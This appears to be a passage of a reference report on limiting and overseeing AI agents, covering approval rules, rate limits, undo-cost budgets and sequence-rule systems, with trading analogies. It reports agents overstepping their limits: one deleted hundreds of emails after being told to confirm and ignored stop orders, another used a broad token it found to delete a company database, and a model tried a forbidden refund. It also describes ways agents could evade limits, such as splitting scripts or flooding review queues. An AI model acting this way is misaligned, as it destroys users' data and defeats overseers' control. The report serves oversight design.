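### Should the law require approvals?

Some governance frameworks want people to make the final decision whenever a high-risk system is involved. The EU's AI Act, the best-known law on the subject, is less specific. Article 14 covers systems that the law classes as high-risk, such as those that screen job applicants, and its requirements don't apply yet. As Mitchell and colleagues summarise it, people must be able to watch for anomalies, interpret the system's output, guard against trusting it too much, and intervene or override it. The article also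 calls for a stop button or something similar, and for oversight that suits the system's risk and autonomy, but it doesn't require a person to approve every action. Its strictest rule concerns remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces in a crowd, where two people generally have to confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Anthropic warns lawmakers against requiring approval of every action, which it expects would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It wants rules to focus on whether people can monitor an agent and step in. Its main evidence is that experienced users approve fewer individual actions and interrupt more often. It also found that people were involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones, perhaps because approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps.

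This evidence shows what users prefer, which may not be what is safest. Claude classified the reasons people gave Claude Code for interrupting it, and most concerned getting the work done. In 32% of cases they were supplying missing information or corrections, and in 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. Stopping the agent from causing serious damage was not among the common reasons. Anthropic acknowledges that nearly all of these sessions involved software, which people can test before releasing it. An email to a customer can't be tested once it has been sent. Anthropic also sells agents, and customers get more out of them with fewer interruptions.

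Supporters of required approvals have a good argument when an action is irreversible, because monitoring catches it too late. A regulator can also check whether someone approved an action far more easily than whether someone was "in a position" to intervene. But a recorded approval doesn't prove that anyone read the request. Claude Code's users reject whole plans far more often than single permission prompts, which suggests that people may give more thought to fewer, larger decisions. It could also mean that the plans were more often flawed than the single actions.

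Article 14 doesn't require approval of every action and Anthropic doesn't oppose all approvals, so the two sides are closer than they first appear. The queue calculation supports requiring approval for only the eight most consequential of the shop's 300 actions. A law that required approval of all 300 would either stretch an hour of the agent's work to 160 minutes or lead the reviewer to approve actions without reading them.

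An experiment could establish whether reviewers really would stop reading, and how soon. Turan proposes measuring the fatigue curve with real reviewers instead of assuming it. A fuller experiment would randomly assign people to approve every action, approve only the most consequential ones, or watch the agent with a stop button. All of them would supervise the same agents in a copy of a real workplace where researchers had planted harmful actions. The main measure would be how many person-minutes of damage got through in each group for the same amount of finished work.

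The researchers would also need to vary the number of requests per hour and the breaks between them, to separate the effect of a fast pace from that of a long shift. They could check whether supervision erodes skill, as Mitchell and colleagues expect, by having some people practise the work unaided and repeating the test after several months.

Such an experiment is practical. To distinguish a 20% miss rate from a 10% one, each group would need about 200 planted harmful actions, or somewhat more because one person's mistakes tend to be alike. These actions should be rare, since people easily miss what they seldom see. If one in every 100 reviews contained a planted action and each person did 48 reviews an hour, a group would need a little over 400 hours, which ten people could complete in about a week. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*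 lists the oversight of agents as one of three things the company wants to measure for the public. The company also plans to give outside evaluators access to its systems, and they could plant the harmful actions.

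## Does slowing an agent down reduce harm?

If the inequality above is right, an agent that works at half the rate can do less damage before someone stops it. Some see speed as a danger because a fast system can repeat an error thousands of times before anyone corrects it. Others think only permissions matter, because an agent needs permission to delete a database and can then do it in one action, however slowly it works. Slowing an agent may also make a system less safe, for instance when the agent has to defend a network against a fast attack.

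Finance has the longest record of limiting automated action. Trading programs follow fixed rules, unlike agents, but both can repeat a mistake very quickly. Exchanges also keep exact records of what the programs do.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, a program at Knight Capital, an American broker, began buying and selling shares that nobody had meant to trade. In about 45 minutes it made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks, and Knight lost over $460 million. The details come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order that settled the Securities and Exchange Commission's case against the firm.

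The program split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. One old feature, which Knight stopped using in 2003, relied on a counter to stop trading once a customer's order was complete. In 2005, Knight moved the counter to a different point in the program and didn't retest the old feature. In July 2012, a technician installed new software on seven of the program's eight servers and missed the eighth. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old feature. When 212 customer orders with that setting reached the eighth server, it ran the old feature without a working counter and kept trading.

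The SEC argues that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading "can turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event". The 212 orders led to an average of about 19,000 trades each, while a person typing one order every ten seconds would have placed only 270 orders in the 45 minutes.

A cap on speed would still have been a poor remedy by itself. The program averaged about 1,500 trades a second. Capped at 100 a second, it would have made 270,000 trades in the same time. Knight would have lost about $31 million if the loss had shrunk in proportion. A much lower cap could have interfered with normal business, since the program usually handled at least 1% of all trading in US-listed shares.

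Knight took so long to respond partly because nobody knew what to switch off. Before the market opened, its systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the old feature by name, but these weren't designed as alerts and staff generally didn't read such messages. When the market opened, senior staff saw large holdings building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where they came from. Knight then tried to fix the problem by removing the new software from the seven servers that were working, which made things worse because those servers began running the old feature too.

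A limit on the total amount at stake would have stopped the losses. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unexplained holdings accumulated, but no program enforced it. By the end, Knight had bought about $3.5 billion of shares and sold about $3.15 billion of shares it didn't own. If it traded at a steady pace, that was about $2.5 million a second, so a program that blocked new orders at $2 million would have taken effect within the first second. It might sometimes have blocked legitimate trades, because the account also held other positions, but a few false alarms would have cost far less than $460 million. The pre-trade credit checks described earlier work in the same way.

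### Charging for messages

Four months before Knight's loss, Italy and Canada both began charging trading firms for sending too many messages. Many of the fastest firms are market makers, which continually offer to buy and sell the same shares. They earn the spread, the gap between their buying and selling prices. A fee might discourage manipulation, but it might also lead market makers to offer worse prices.

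The Milan exchange charged firms that sent more than 100 orders for every trade they made in a day. The fee was 1 to 2.5 cents per extra order, up to €1,000 a day. *Order-to-trade ratios and market liquidity* (Friederich and Payne, 2015) compared 51 Italian stocks with 51 similar ones from other European countries, in the two months before and after the change. Spreads didn't change relative to the other countries, but the amount on offer fell by 20% at the best prices and by 30% across the five best price levels. Price impact, meaning how far trades moved the price, rose by about 45%. The amount on offer also fell across all exchanges combined, so trading hadn't just moved to rival exchanges.

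*Curbing the growth of stock trading?* studied the same fee over a longer period, 2011 to 2013, and found no meaningful effect. Because the two studies used different methods and periods, the Italian evidence doesn't give a firm estimate of such a fee's effect.

Canada's regulator charged about 0.02 cents per message. The number of messages fell by about 30%, perhaps because firms couldn't predict how much they would owe. *Do retail traders suffer from high frequency traders?* (Malinova, Park and Riordan, 2013) reports that spreads rose by 9% and that small investors paid no more than before when they traded immediately at the quoted price. Another version of the study, *Do Retail Investors Suffer from High Frequency Traders?*, reports that spreads rose by 13% and that small investors paid 9% more.

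Large investors may have gained from the fee. Korajczyk and Murphy (2019), in *High-Frequency Market Making to Large Institutional Trades*, examined about 1.2 million large trades in Canada. The price impact of these trades fell by about 15% after the fee was introduced, probably because fast firms found it harder to adjust their offers during a big trade. Only trades above roughly $2 million became cheaper overall, because a fixed cost of about 0.03% of each trade's value offset the gain on smaller ones.

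Oslo's exchange designed its fee more carefully. It allowed 70 orders per trade over a month before charging, and it didn't count orders that stayed open for more than a second or improved on the best available price. Jørgensen, Skjeltorp and Ødegaard, in *Throttling hyperactive robots*, found that firms sent fewer orders per trade while spreads and the amount on offer stayed about the same. They credit the exemptions, which covered orders that benefit other traders. A shop does something similar when it lets its agent read files freely and limits only the emails it sends.

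None of these studies measured whether the fees prevented accidents, and the fees would hardly have affected Knight. The Italian fee applied to orders that didn't lead to trades, but millions of Knight's orders did. Canada's rules also included a charge of about 5.5 cents per trade, so 4 million trades would have cost about $220,000, less than 0.05% of what Knight lost.

### Delays of a few milliseconds

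An exchange can also delay orders directly, with what traders call a speed bump. In 2015, the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began holding most incoming orders for a random one to three milliseconds. It exempted large orders that would wait on the exchange for someone else to accept them. These rules gave market makers time to withdraw an outdated offer before a faster firm could take it.

*Speed Segmentation on Exchanges* (Anderson, Andrews and colleagues, 2018) found no material change in trading costs across the Canadian market after the Alpha exchange was redesigned to include a delay, compared with either earlier costs or similar American stocks. Frequent users of Alpha completed more of their orders, though large investors among them paid slightly more. An earlier study by Chen and others concluded that the redesign made trading more expensive. Anderson and colleagues say they could identify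 small investors' orders more reliably with their data. Alpha also changed its fees and minimum order sizes on the same day, so neither study isolates the effect of the delay.

In *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"* (2022), Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill measured the races to trade at outdated prices that such delays are meant to prevent. They used London Stock Exchange records that include failed attempts to trade, which show who lost each race. For the largest companies, each stock had about one race a minute. Races typically lasted 5 to 10 millionths of a second and accounted for about a fifth of trading volume. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that ending the races altogether would make trading about 17% cheaper. This doesn't contradict the finding from Alpha, because only one exchange added a delay in that case and fast firms could still race elsewhere.

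Whether a limit slows an agent enough depends on who or what has to react. A three-millisecond delay is too short to help a person, but it can be long enough for a market maker's program.

### The deleted inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment research at Meta's superintelligence lab, gave the AI agent OpenClaw access to her email and told it to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages without asking. Krebs on Security (2026) describes screenshots of her ordering it to stop. "I couldn't stop it from my phone," she wrote, and she ran to her computer to end it. *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (OECD, 2026) reports that the agent deleted hundreds of emails.

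Yue called it a "rookie mistake". Ahmed (2026) recounts in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* that Yue had tested the agent on a small "toy" inbox before running it on her real one, which was too large for the instructions she had used. Ahmed also mentions "compaction effects". Compaction replaces a long conversation with a shorter summary so that the model can continue, and the summary may omit an instruction.

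A speed limit suits this case because each deletion did little harm, the owner was watching, and she needed only enough time to reach her computer. If the agent deleted two emails a second and she took two minutes to stop it, it would have deleted 240 emails. A bucket limit of 10 deletions a minute, with bursts of up to 10, would have allowed at most 30. The limit would have to be in a separate program, since the agent could lose a limit in its instructions just as it apparently lost the request to confirm.

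A working stop button on her phone might have prevented even more harm. If it had taken her ten seconds to press, the agent would have deleted only 20 emails, even at full speed. Restricting permissions helps less, because an agent that tidies an inbox needs to delete or archive messages. Knight's program likewise needed permission to trade, and in both cases the harm came from doing a permitted thing too many times.

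### The deleted database

In the PocketOS deletion of April 2026, by contrast, the agent erased the company's database and backups with one call to Railway, which hosted them, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. Railway's own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that the deletion was a single command. The agent had found a password-like token on the user's computer that gave it access to everything in the account. Nobody had asked it to delete a database, but it had decided that doing so would help fix an unrelated problem.

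A limit of one call an hour would still have allowed that call. PocketOS's founder was monitoring the agent at the time and could do nothing, according to ICAEW's *AI agents behaving badly*. The deletion also didn't require an agent's speed. Eleven days earlier, a user reported in Railway's *Postgress volume lost* (2026) that they had deleted the wrong storage volume, which held a live business's data. A Railway employee replied that deletion by this route was immediate and permanent.

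People who stress permissions can fairly cite this case. A token limited to the project the agent was working on might have kept it away from the live database. Abdelwahab says Railway offered narrower tokens but didn't make clear which to choose. Railway has an interest in how people assign blame, though it also admits faults in its own system.

Railway restored the database in full from separate copies it keeps in case of disasters, although its website had made the backups look unavailable. Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026) announces that this kind of deletion now takes 48 hours to become final, a rule that already applied to deletions made through the website. An agent can still send the command instantly and take a service offline, but the owner has two days to recover the data.

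This remedy delays the effect of an action without slowing the agent. Abdelwahab states the principle as "make the destructive thing slow, make the recoverable thing fast". The remedy works only for actions whose effects don't need to be immediate.

### When defenders need speed

Slowing a defender down can be dangerous when an attacker is moving fast. Krebs on Security describes an attack in which an apparently low-skilled hacker used several commercial AI services to break into more than 600 network security devices in five weeks, or about one every 84 minutes. A company that took a day to approve each defensive step could easily fall behind.

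But this attack is weak evidence that defenders need faster agents. The hacker looked for devices with weak passwords and no second login check, and moved on when a target was well protected. Setting better passwords in advance would have helped more than reacting quickly.

The Canadian fee is a clearer example. A market maker protects itself by withdrawing offers when news arrives, and each withdrawal is a message. Malinova and colleagues cite a letter from Getco, a fast trading firm, which warned that updating its offers less often would increase its risk and so widen spreads. Getco had money at stake, but spreads did widen.

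An agent's limit should therefore exempt a few protective actions, such as locking a hacked account or halting a faulty script. The list has to be short because actions meant to fix a problem can make it worse. Knight's staff believed they were fixing the problem when they removed the new software, and a broad exemption for "repairs" would have let an agent in their place make the same mistake just as fast.

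### When slowing helps

Slowing an agent reduces harm when the harm builds up over many actions, a person or a program is watching, and the response delay is short compared with the time the harm takes to build up. If an agent does h units of harm per action at r actions per minute, the harm after a response delay of T minutes is

the smaller of h × r × T and H,

where H is the most harm the agent could do if nobody stopped it. Slowing the agent makes no difference as long as h × r × T remains above H.

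Suppose an inbox holds 600 emails and a faulty agent is deleting them all.

| Deletions per minute | Lost if stopped after 2 minutes | Lost if stopped after 10 minutes | Lost if nobody stops it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 240 | 600 | 600 |
| 60 | 120 | 600 | 600 |
| 10 | 20 | 100 | 600 |

Halving the agent's speed saves 120 emails if the owner reacts in two minutes, but none if the owner takes ten. The slower owner would save emails only if the agent made fewer than 60 deletions a minute. If nobody is watching, the agent deletes everything at any speed, and only a cap on total deletions would help. The agent's speed also doesn't matter if one action can do all the harm, as in the PocketOS case.

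Slowing also does little to reduce unrelated mistakes. If one in every 100 of the shop's emails is wrong, each for a different reason, a slower agent sends as many wrong emails over the whole job. Slowing helps when one cause makes many actions go wrong, because it leaves time to stop the agent after the first few.

### What slowing would cost the shop

Suppose the shop makes its agent run the script that overwrites customer records in ten spaced-out batches, as described earlier. Someone who responds within five minutes then faces at most 60 person-minutes of repair.

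How much work the agent loses depends on whether it has other work to do between batches. If it does, it loses only the 54 seconds it spends writing nine extra calls, which is 4.5 human-minutes of work at the log's speed-up of 5. If it has finished everything else and has to wait, the last batch starts about 32 minutes after the first, and the agent could have done about 160 human-minutes of work in that time.

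A cap on all tool calls would slow the agent far more. Since any call could be a batch that takes 25 person-minutes to undo, the agent could make only two calls in any five minutes without risking more than 60 person-minutes of repair. The hour's work, now 309 calls, would take almost 13 hours, while a skilled person could do it in five.

If someone stops a faulty script within five minutes, only two batches will have run, and the shop avoids 200 of the 250 person-minutes of repair. If a minute of repair counts the same as a minute of work, and the agent can do other work between batches, the limit saves time overall when the script is wrong more than about 2% of the time. If the agent has to sit idle between batches, the script would have to be wrong 80% of the time. A one-minute review before the script runs would take less time than the limit in either case, provided the reviewer could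 spot the error by reading.

These break-even points leave out lost customers and other harm that can't be repaired, so they understate the case for slowing. They also leave out the cost of having someone on call. The shop's limit would be easier to justify for a script whose errors took days to fix.

### What incident records would have to include

Public reports rarely contain enough detail to test whether slowing an agent down would have reduced harm. The OECD's entry on Yue's inbox gives the rough number of deleted emails but not how quickly the agent deleted them or how long she took to reach her computer. Without those two numbers, nobody can calculate how many emails a given limit would have saved.

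A useful record would include the time and effect of every action from the first wrong one onward. It would also show when a warning first appeared, when someone noticed it, when they tried to stop the agent and when it stopped. Investigators would also need to know what permissions and limits were in force and how long the repair took. They could then replay the log under a slower limit and count the damage that the stop would have prevented. The SEC's order on Knight comes close to this standard, but the SEC needed 14 months and its regulatory powers to produce it.

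To measure how risky speed is, researchers would need logs from uneventful runs as well as incidents, because fast agents may also do more work. They could then compare the damage per hour of useful work at different speeds. They would also need records of near misses, because an effective limit turns some disasters into minor events that nobody reports.

The strongest evidence would come from an experiment by a company that hosts agents. The company could apply a speed limit to a random half of its customers, give everyone the same permissions, and compare the total damage after several months. If one agent-hour in 10,000 led to a serious incident, each group would need about 500,000 agent-hours to produce 50 incidents. Even that might not be enough if one enormous loss made up most of the damage. A second experiment could vary permissions while keeping speed the same, to show directly whether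 speed or permissions matter more.

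## Which measures could support a limit

A company that ran either experiment would first have to choose what its speed limit should count. A measure can describe agents well and still make a poor limit, because people and agents change what they do once a limit depends on that measure.

A recent argument about the pace of AI development shows how hard it is to choose a measure for a limit. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies agree not to cross common limits until they could understand and monitor their models better. The limits would be based on pretraining loss, which measures how badly a language model predicts text after the first stage of its training, and on other measurements. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan (2026), calls loss "an excellent research tool" in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, but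 sees three drawbacks in basing a limit on it. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), two of the problems Anthropic raises are that companies would put more effort into reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that loss doesn't cover, and that they could use the extra time to find better training methods. The later stage matters a lot, since OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

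In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) would accept a loss limit as one rule among several. They warn that companies could game it, for instance by building a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. Such a model would presumably predict ordinary text badly and so stay within the limit.

The shop's agent can get around a limit in similar ways. It can merge its tool calls if the limit counts calls, or ask a needless question if the limit depends on how long it has worked alone.

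### Five tests

A measure that is going to support a limit on agents should pass five tests:

- Regrouping: the total stays the same when an agent does the same work in fewer, larger calls or in more, smaller ones.
- Splitting: the total stays the same when several agents share the work.
- Known in advance: a program can work out the amount before the action happens, while it can still refuse.
- Hard to misreport: neither the agent nor its owner can easily give a false figure.
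- Fits the overseer: the amount has some connection to what the person in charge can check, or can stop in time.

| Measure | Regrouping | Splitting | Known in advance | Hard to misreport | Fits the overseer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calls per minute | Fails: one script can replace 240 file reads | Partly: calls add up only if someone can link the agents | Passes: a program counts each call before allowing it | Passes: the gateway counts, not the agent | Partly: more calls mean more to check, but 252 of the log's 300 changed nothing |
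| Unattended time | Partly: merged calls need less writing, so the run ends sooner | Fails: ten agents could do the hour's work in six minutes | Passes: anyone can read a clock | Partly: a careless click can restart the clock | Partly: it decides when a person looks, whatever has happened by then |
| Speed-up | Passes: the job is still five human hours | Partly: human hours add up if someone can link the agents | Fails: it depends on whether the work succeeds | Fails: estimates of human time are often off by a factor of two or three | Fails: it leaves out failed work |
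| Computation | Partly: merged calls need fewer tokens | Partly: a bill covers one account, and an owner can have several | Partly: a cap can cut the model off, but nobody knows what a job will need | Passes: the company running the model counts the tokens | Fails: a dangerous call can use as few tokens as a harmless one |
| Consequence rate | Passes, if undo costs add up | Partly: undo costs add up if someone can link the agents | Partly: the undo cost is an estimate | Fails: an owner can set the weights too low | Passes: with the response delay, it gives the most harm possible before a stop |

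No measure passes all five tests. The consequence rate is the only one that suits the overseer well, but it is among the easiest to falsify. Calls and computation are hard to falsify but are weak indicators of harm. For a shop, the consequence rate is the best basis for a limit, because the shopkeeper has no reason to cheat on a limit that protects the shop's own records. A regulator dealing with owners who would rather have no limit might reasonably prefer computation.

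Splitting work among agents is a problem for every measure, because whoever enforces the limit may not know that ten agents belong to one owner. Anthropic says it cannot reliably link separate requests from its business customers into one agent's session. It can do this for Claude Code, its own product, but customers build most other agents, and Anthropic sees only the requests those agents send. It could instead limit each paying account, but an owner can open several accounts or buy from several companies.

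It is better to count actions at the systems that agents act on. The shop has one customer database and one mail server, and every change or email goes through them, whichever agent or model it comes from. Counting there doesn't require knowing how many agents exist.

### Four limits used together

The combination below is this reference's own proposal. Nobody has tested it as a whole, and the numbers are examples chosen for the one-hour log.

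1. A shared bucket. All the agents acting for one owner draw on a single bucket limit, which charges each action its undo cost. The bucket holds at most 30 person-minutes of credit and refills at 1 person-minute a minute.
2. A ceiling on each action. If an action would take more than 20 person-minutes to undo, a person decides whether it goes ahead. So does anything that no amount of work could repair, unless the owner forbids it outright.
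3. A cap on reviews. One person decides at most six requests an hour, and any others wait.
4. A budget for each unattended run. The agents must stop making changes once they have used 60 person-minutes since someone last checked their work. A clock ends the run after two hours even if they have used less.

AWS's *Securing AI agents with temporal policies in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* (2026) describes similar rules for an imaginary private bank. The bank's agent can trade up to $60,000 in total per session. Any trade over $25,000 needs an adviser's approval, and each approval covers one trade. After 15 minutes without contact from the adviser, the agent can no longer trade, but it can still look up prices. The shop could likewise let an agent that has used up its budget keep reading files and running tests, which take no effort to undo, until the shopkeeper has time to look.

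The bank's rules don't limit how many approvals the adviser has to give. With a busy agent, that would be the weak point.

### The one-hour log under these limits

The shopkeeper needs ten minutes to notice a problem and stop the agent. In that time the agent can spend a full bucket and ten minutes of refill, so the most that can be at stake before a stop is

30 + 1 × 10 = 40 person-minutes.

This covers only what the agent does without asking. The script that overwrites the customer records would take 250 person-minutes to undo, so the agent has to ask the shopkeeper before running it. If the shopkeeper approves it by mistake, the shop could face all 250 person-minutes of repair at once, and none of the other limits would help.

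Without the script, the actions in the log could take 80 person-minutes to repair: 4 for the edits, 60 for the emails and 16 for the deployment. The bucket allows up to 30 + 60 = 90 in an hour, so the work fits, but only if the agent spreads it out, because the bucket stops filling once it is full. If the agent saved everything for the last ten minutes, it could use only 40 by the end of the hour and would need another 40 minutes to finish.

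The shop would notice the limit when the agent sends emails. If all six were ready at once and the bucket was full, three would go out immediately and the others at ten-minute intervals, the last one after half an hour. Without a limit, the agent sends all six in 48 seconds. Most customers wouldn't mind the wait, and if every email contained the same mistake, half would still be unsent just before the ten-minute mark.

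#### The run budget

The bucket's figure of 40 person-minutes holds only if someone responds within ten minutes. Nobody will respond overnight, so in eight hours the bucket alone would let through 30 + 480 = 510 person-minutes, but the run budget stops the agent at 60.

The budget hardly interferes on an ordinary day. Excluding the script, the agent's logged work averages 1.3 person-minutes per minute, so it would use up 60 person-minutes in about 45 minutes. Its runs of 40 and 20 minutes both fit, provided that the shopkeeper also checks its work when answering its question, since an answer alone shouldn't restart the budget.

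An agent that only reads files uses none of its budget and can work for the full two hours. The time limit covers problems that the undo weights miss, such as an agent that repeats steps without making progress or one whose actions have the wrong weights.

#### The cap on reviews

In the logged hour, the shopkeeper has one script to approve and one run to check. If each takes five minutes, the work takes ten minutes in total, and the queue formula gives a mean delay of six minutes. At the cap of six requests an hour, the work takes up half the shopkeeper's time and the mean delay rises to ten minutes. At eleven requests an hour, the mean delay would reach an hour.

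Two rules keep an agent from getting around the cap. A request that has waited too long for approval must stay refused, because an agent could otherwise get anything approved by sending a flood of requests. An action that is under the ceiling but has no credit left must wait for the bucket to refill instead of going to the shopkeeper. Otherwise, a faster agent would move its extra emails into the review queue.

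#### Cutting the script into pieces

The agent could avoid the ceiling by writing a program that sends the 5,000 record changes to the database one at a time. Each change would take only 0.05 person-minutes to undo, so none would need approval.

This doesn't reduce the total charge, which is still 250. The bucket would let the first 600 changes through at once and 20 a minute after that. If someone stopped the program within ten minutes, at most 800 records would have changed. If nobody noticed, the run budget would end the run after half an hour, at 1,200 records. A ceiling without a bucket would have let all 5,000 through. AWS warns of the same problem when an agent places a series of orders, each below the approval threshold, and nothing tracks their total.

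#### Ten agents

If the shop ran ten agents, the amount at stake before a stop would stay at 40 person-minutes with one shared bucket but rise to 400 if each agent had its own.

The drawback is that ten agents can't do ten times as much as one. Ten copies of the logged hour, without the scripts, contain 800 person-minutes of possible repair, but the bucket allows only 90. The agents could read and test freely, but most of their emails would have to wait.

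If someone could respond faster and stop all ten agents within one minute, the bucket could refill at 10 a minute with the same 40 at stake, and the hourly allowance would rise to 630. But the agents would then use up a run budget of 60 about ten times an hour, and someone would have to check their work each time. One person may do only six reviews an hour, so the shop would need a second overseer. I think it is right for the limit to force the owner to pay for that, because ten agents doing this kind of work need more supervision than one.

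The shop can also make mistakes faster to undo, which a limit on calls per minute would give the owner no reason to do. A tested backup that restores every record would cut the time needed to undo the script from 250 minutes to 10, and the agent could then run it without asking. If the mail server held each email for 15 minutes, the shopkeeper could cancel any that hadn't been sent.

### Rules about sequences of actions

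An undo cost describes a single action, but the order of actions can matter as much as their size. For example, opening a customer's order leaks information only if the agent hasn't confirmed who is asking. Two recent systems can enforce rules about the order of actions.

*Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes Agent-C, a system that checks each tool call while the model is still proposing it. Agent-C keeps a list of every earlier call, its result and the state of the tools. One rule for an online shop lets the agent open an order only if it has already successfully looked up the customer by email, and the order exists and belongs to that customer. Agent-C turns the rules into logical formulas, and a solver checks whether adding the proposed call to the list would break any of them. If it would, the model has to write a different call.

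With open-weight models, Agent-C can interrupt a call partway through and have the model rewrite a single detail. Commercial providers don't reveal all the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C rejects the whole call and requests another.

In simulated customer service for a shop and an airline, Claude Sonnet 4.5 followed the rules 77.4% of the time without Agent-C, and GPT-5 83.7%. With Agent-C, both reached 100%. In one test, a dishonest customer demanded a refund to a PayPal account instead of the card used for the order. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tried to make the refund even though its instructions forbade it, but with Agent-C the agent refused.

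The agents also completed slightly more tasks, up from 71.8% to 75.2% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and from 66.1% to 70.6% for GPT-5. Part of that gain arises because a task counted as complete only if the agent followed the rules while doing it. Both models are more than a year old, and newer ones may break fewer rules unaided. The 100% figure also covers only written rules.

#### Dogwood

In August 2026, Amazon released Dogwood, a language for such rules. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) explains that Amazon's older language, Cedar, evaluates each request separately, while a Dogwood rule can also take into account what the agent has already done. A rule can depend on whether something happened within a certain period, how many times it happened, or what a running total has reached. An example in AWS's *Temporal policies* allows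 an agent to sell shares only if someone approved a sale of the same stock, in the same quantity, within the past hour.

Running totals come close to a bucket limit. If one Dogwood rule capped the undo time of the agent's actions at 40 person-minutes in any ten minutes, and another capped it at 90 in any hour, the shop would have the same protection over those periods. Dogwood adds up a number in each tool call, such as an amount of money, so a program outside the agent's control would have to attach the undo time to each call.

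The total has to include actions that are still under way. InfoQ describes an agent that requests three transfers of $2,000 at the same moment, under a cap of $5,000. A rule that adds up completed transfers allows all three because none has finished, while a rule that adds up requests refuses the third. The shop's bucket should therefore deduct credit for an email when the agent asks to send it, and return the credit if the mail server rejects the email.

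Dogwood can't provide the shared bucket because its history covers only one session. The software making the request supplies the session's ID, and AWS warns that a new session starts a new count. AWS's *Authoring Dogwood policies from natural language in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* gives the example of a cap of ten transfers a day across all of a customer's simultaneous sessions, and says that no rewording would make that cap enforceable. Microsoft's governance software, described earlier, is closer to what the shop needs because it has one bucket for all agents and can count a request as more than one unit.

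Rules about sequences are also easy to get wrong. In AWS's banking example, the spending cap and the approval rule are two separate permissions to trade. Under Dogwood, a request goes ahead if any permission applies and no prohibition does. As printed, the rules could therefore allow an unapproved $30,000 trade because it satisfied the spending cap. The cap also adds up an amount attached to price lookups, not to trades. AWS's guide to writing policies avoids the first mistake by writing caps as prohibitions. It also notes that the automatic checks can confirm that a rule is well formed, but not that it means what its author intended.

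The shopkeeper should therefore try each rule on an old log before relying on it. AgentCore has a setting for this, which records what a rule would have decided but blocks nothing.

### Alarms and outside checks

Calls per minute and computation do not belong among the four limits, but unusual values can show that something is wrong. The shop's agent normally makes five calls a minute, or about nine while it is reading files. If it suddenly makes 30, it may be stuck in a loop, and the shopkeeper should get an alert even if every call can be undone for free.

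Different faults show up in different measures. AWS notes that an agent that keeps retrying a broken tool makes many requests, one that reasons at length uses many tokens, and one doing long research holds a connection open while sending little. An alarm on only one of these measures would miss the other two faults.

Computation is more useful to outsiders, because someone other than the owner measures it. Anthropic calls it "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research, as Wheatley (2026) reports in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*. Anthropic was writing about AI companies, which use far more computation than a shop, but the same check works roughly for a shop that says it runs one agent. An agent like the one in the log writes 150,000 tokens an hour, so a bill for 1.5 million tokens in an hour would suggest that nine others are working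 outside the shared bucket. The agent could also have used the extra tokens to think about a hard problem, so outsiders should ask the shop about a high bill rather than penalize it.

### Where the proposal fails

The bucket, the ceiling and the run budget all use the same weights for how long each action takes to undo, so one wrong weight can defeat all three. If the weight for a wrong email is 10 person-minutes but fixing one takes 30, the agent can still send four before the shopkeeper stops it, and the shop faces 120 person-minutes of repair instead of 40. If someone enters the script as an ordinary file edit, it needs no approval and uses almost no credit. Limits on size give some protection because they don't depend on the weights. For example, the database could refuse any single request that changes more than 100 records.

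The combined harm of several actions isn't always the sum of their individual harms. AWS mentions an agent that approves an insurance claim and denies the same claim seconds later. Either decision might be fine alone, but together they give the customer contradictory answers. A sequence rule can prevent this, but only if someone thought of it beforehand. Adding up harms can also overstate the total. If one backup restores every record, for example, the bucket slows the agent down for no benefit.

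Actions taken through new or general-purpose tools have no reliable undo cost. Treating them all as above the ceiling is cautious but quickly becomes impractical. If the shop's agent ran its twelve tests and its script through one general tool for running programs, the shopkeeper would have 13 requests to decide in an hour and could handle only six. To avoid this, the shop would have to give the agent a separate tool for running tests that can't reach the customer database. Setting that up takes work, and the agent would lose some of the flexibility that made it useful.

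Owners can evade the limits by registering agents under different companies, buying from several model providers, setting every weight low or paying someone to approve requests without reading them. Sequence rules don't help, since the owner writes them. Banks, mail providers and hosting companies could enforce some limits from outside, because they already know which customer is responsible for each payment, email or deletion. But each would see only the activity that goes through its own service, and an agent working entirely on the owner's computers might never use any of them.
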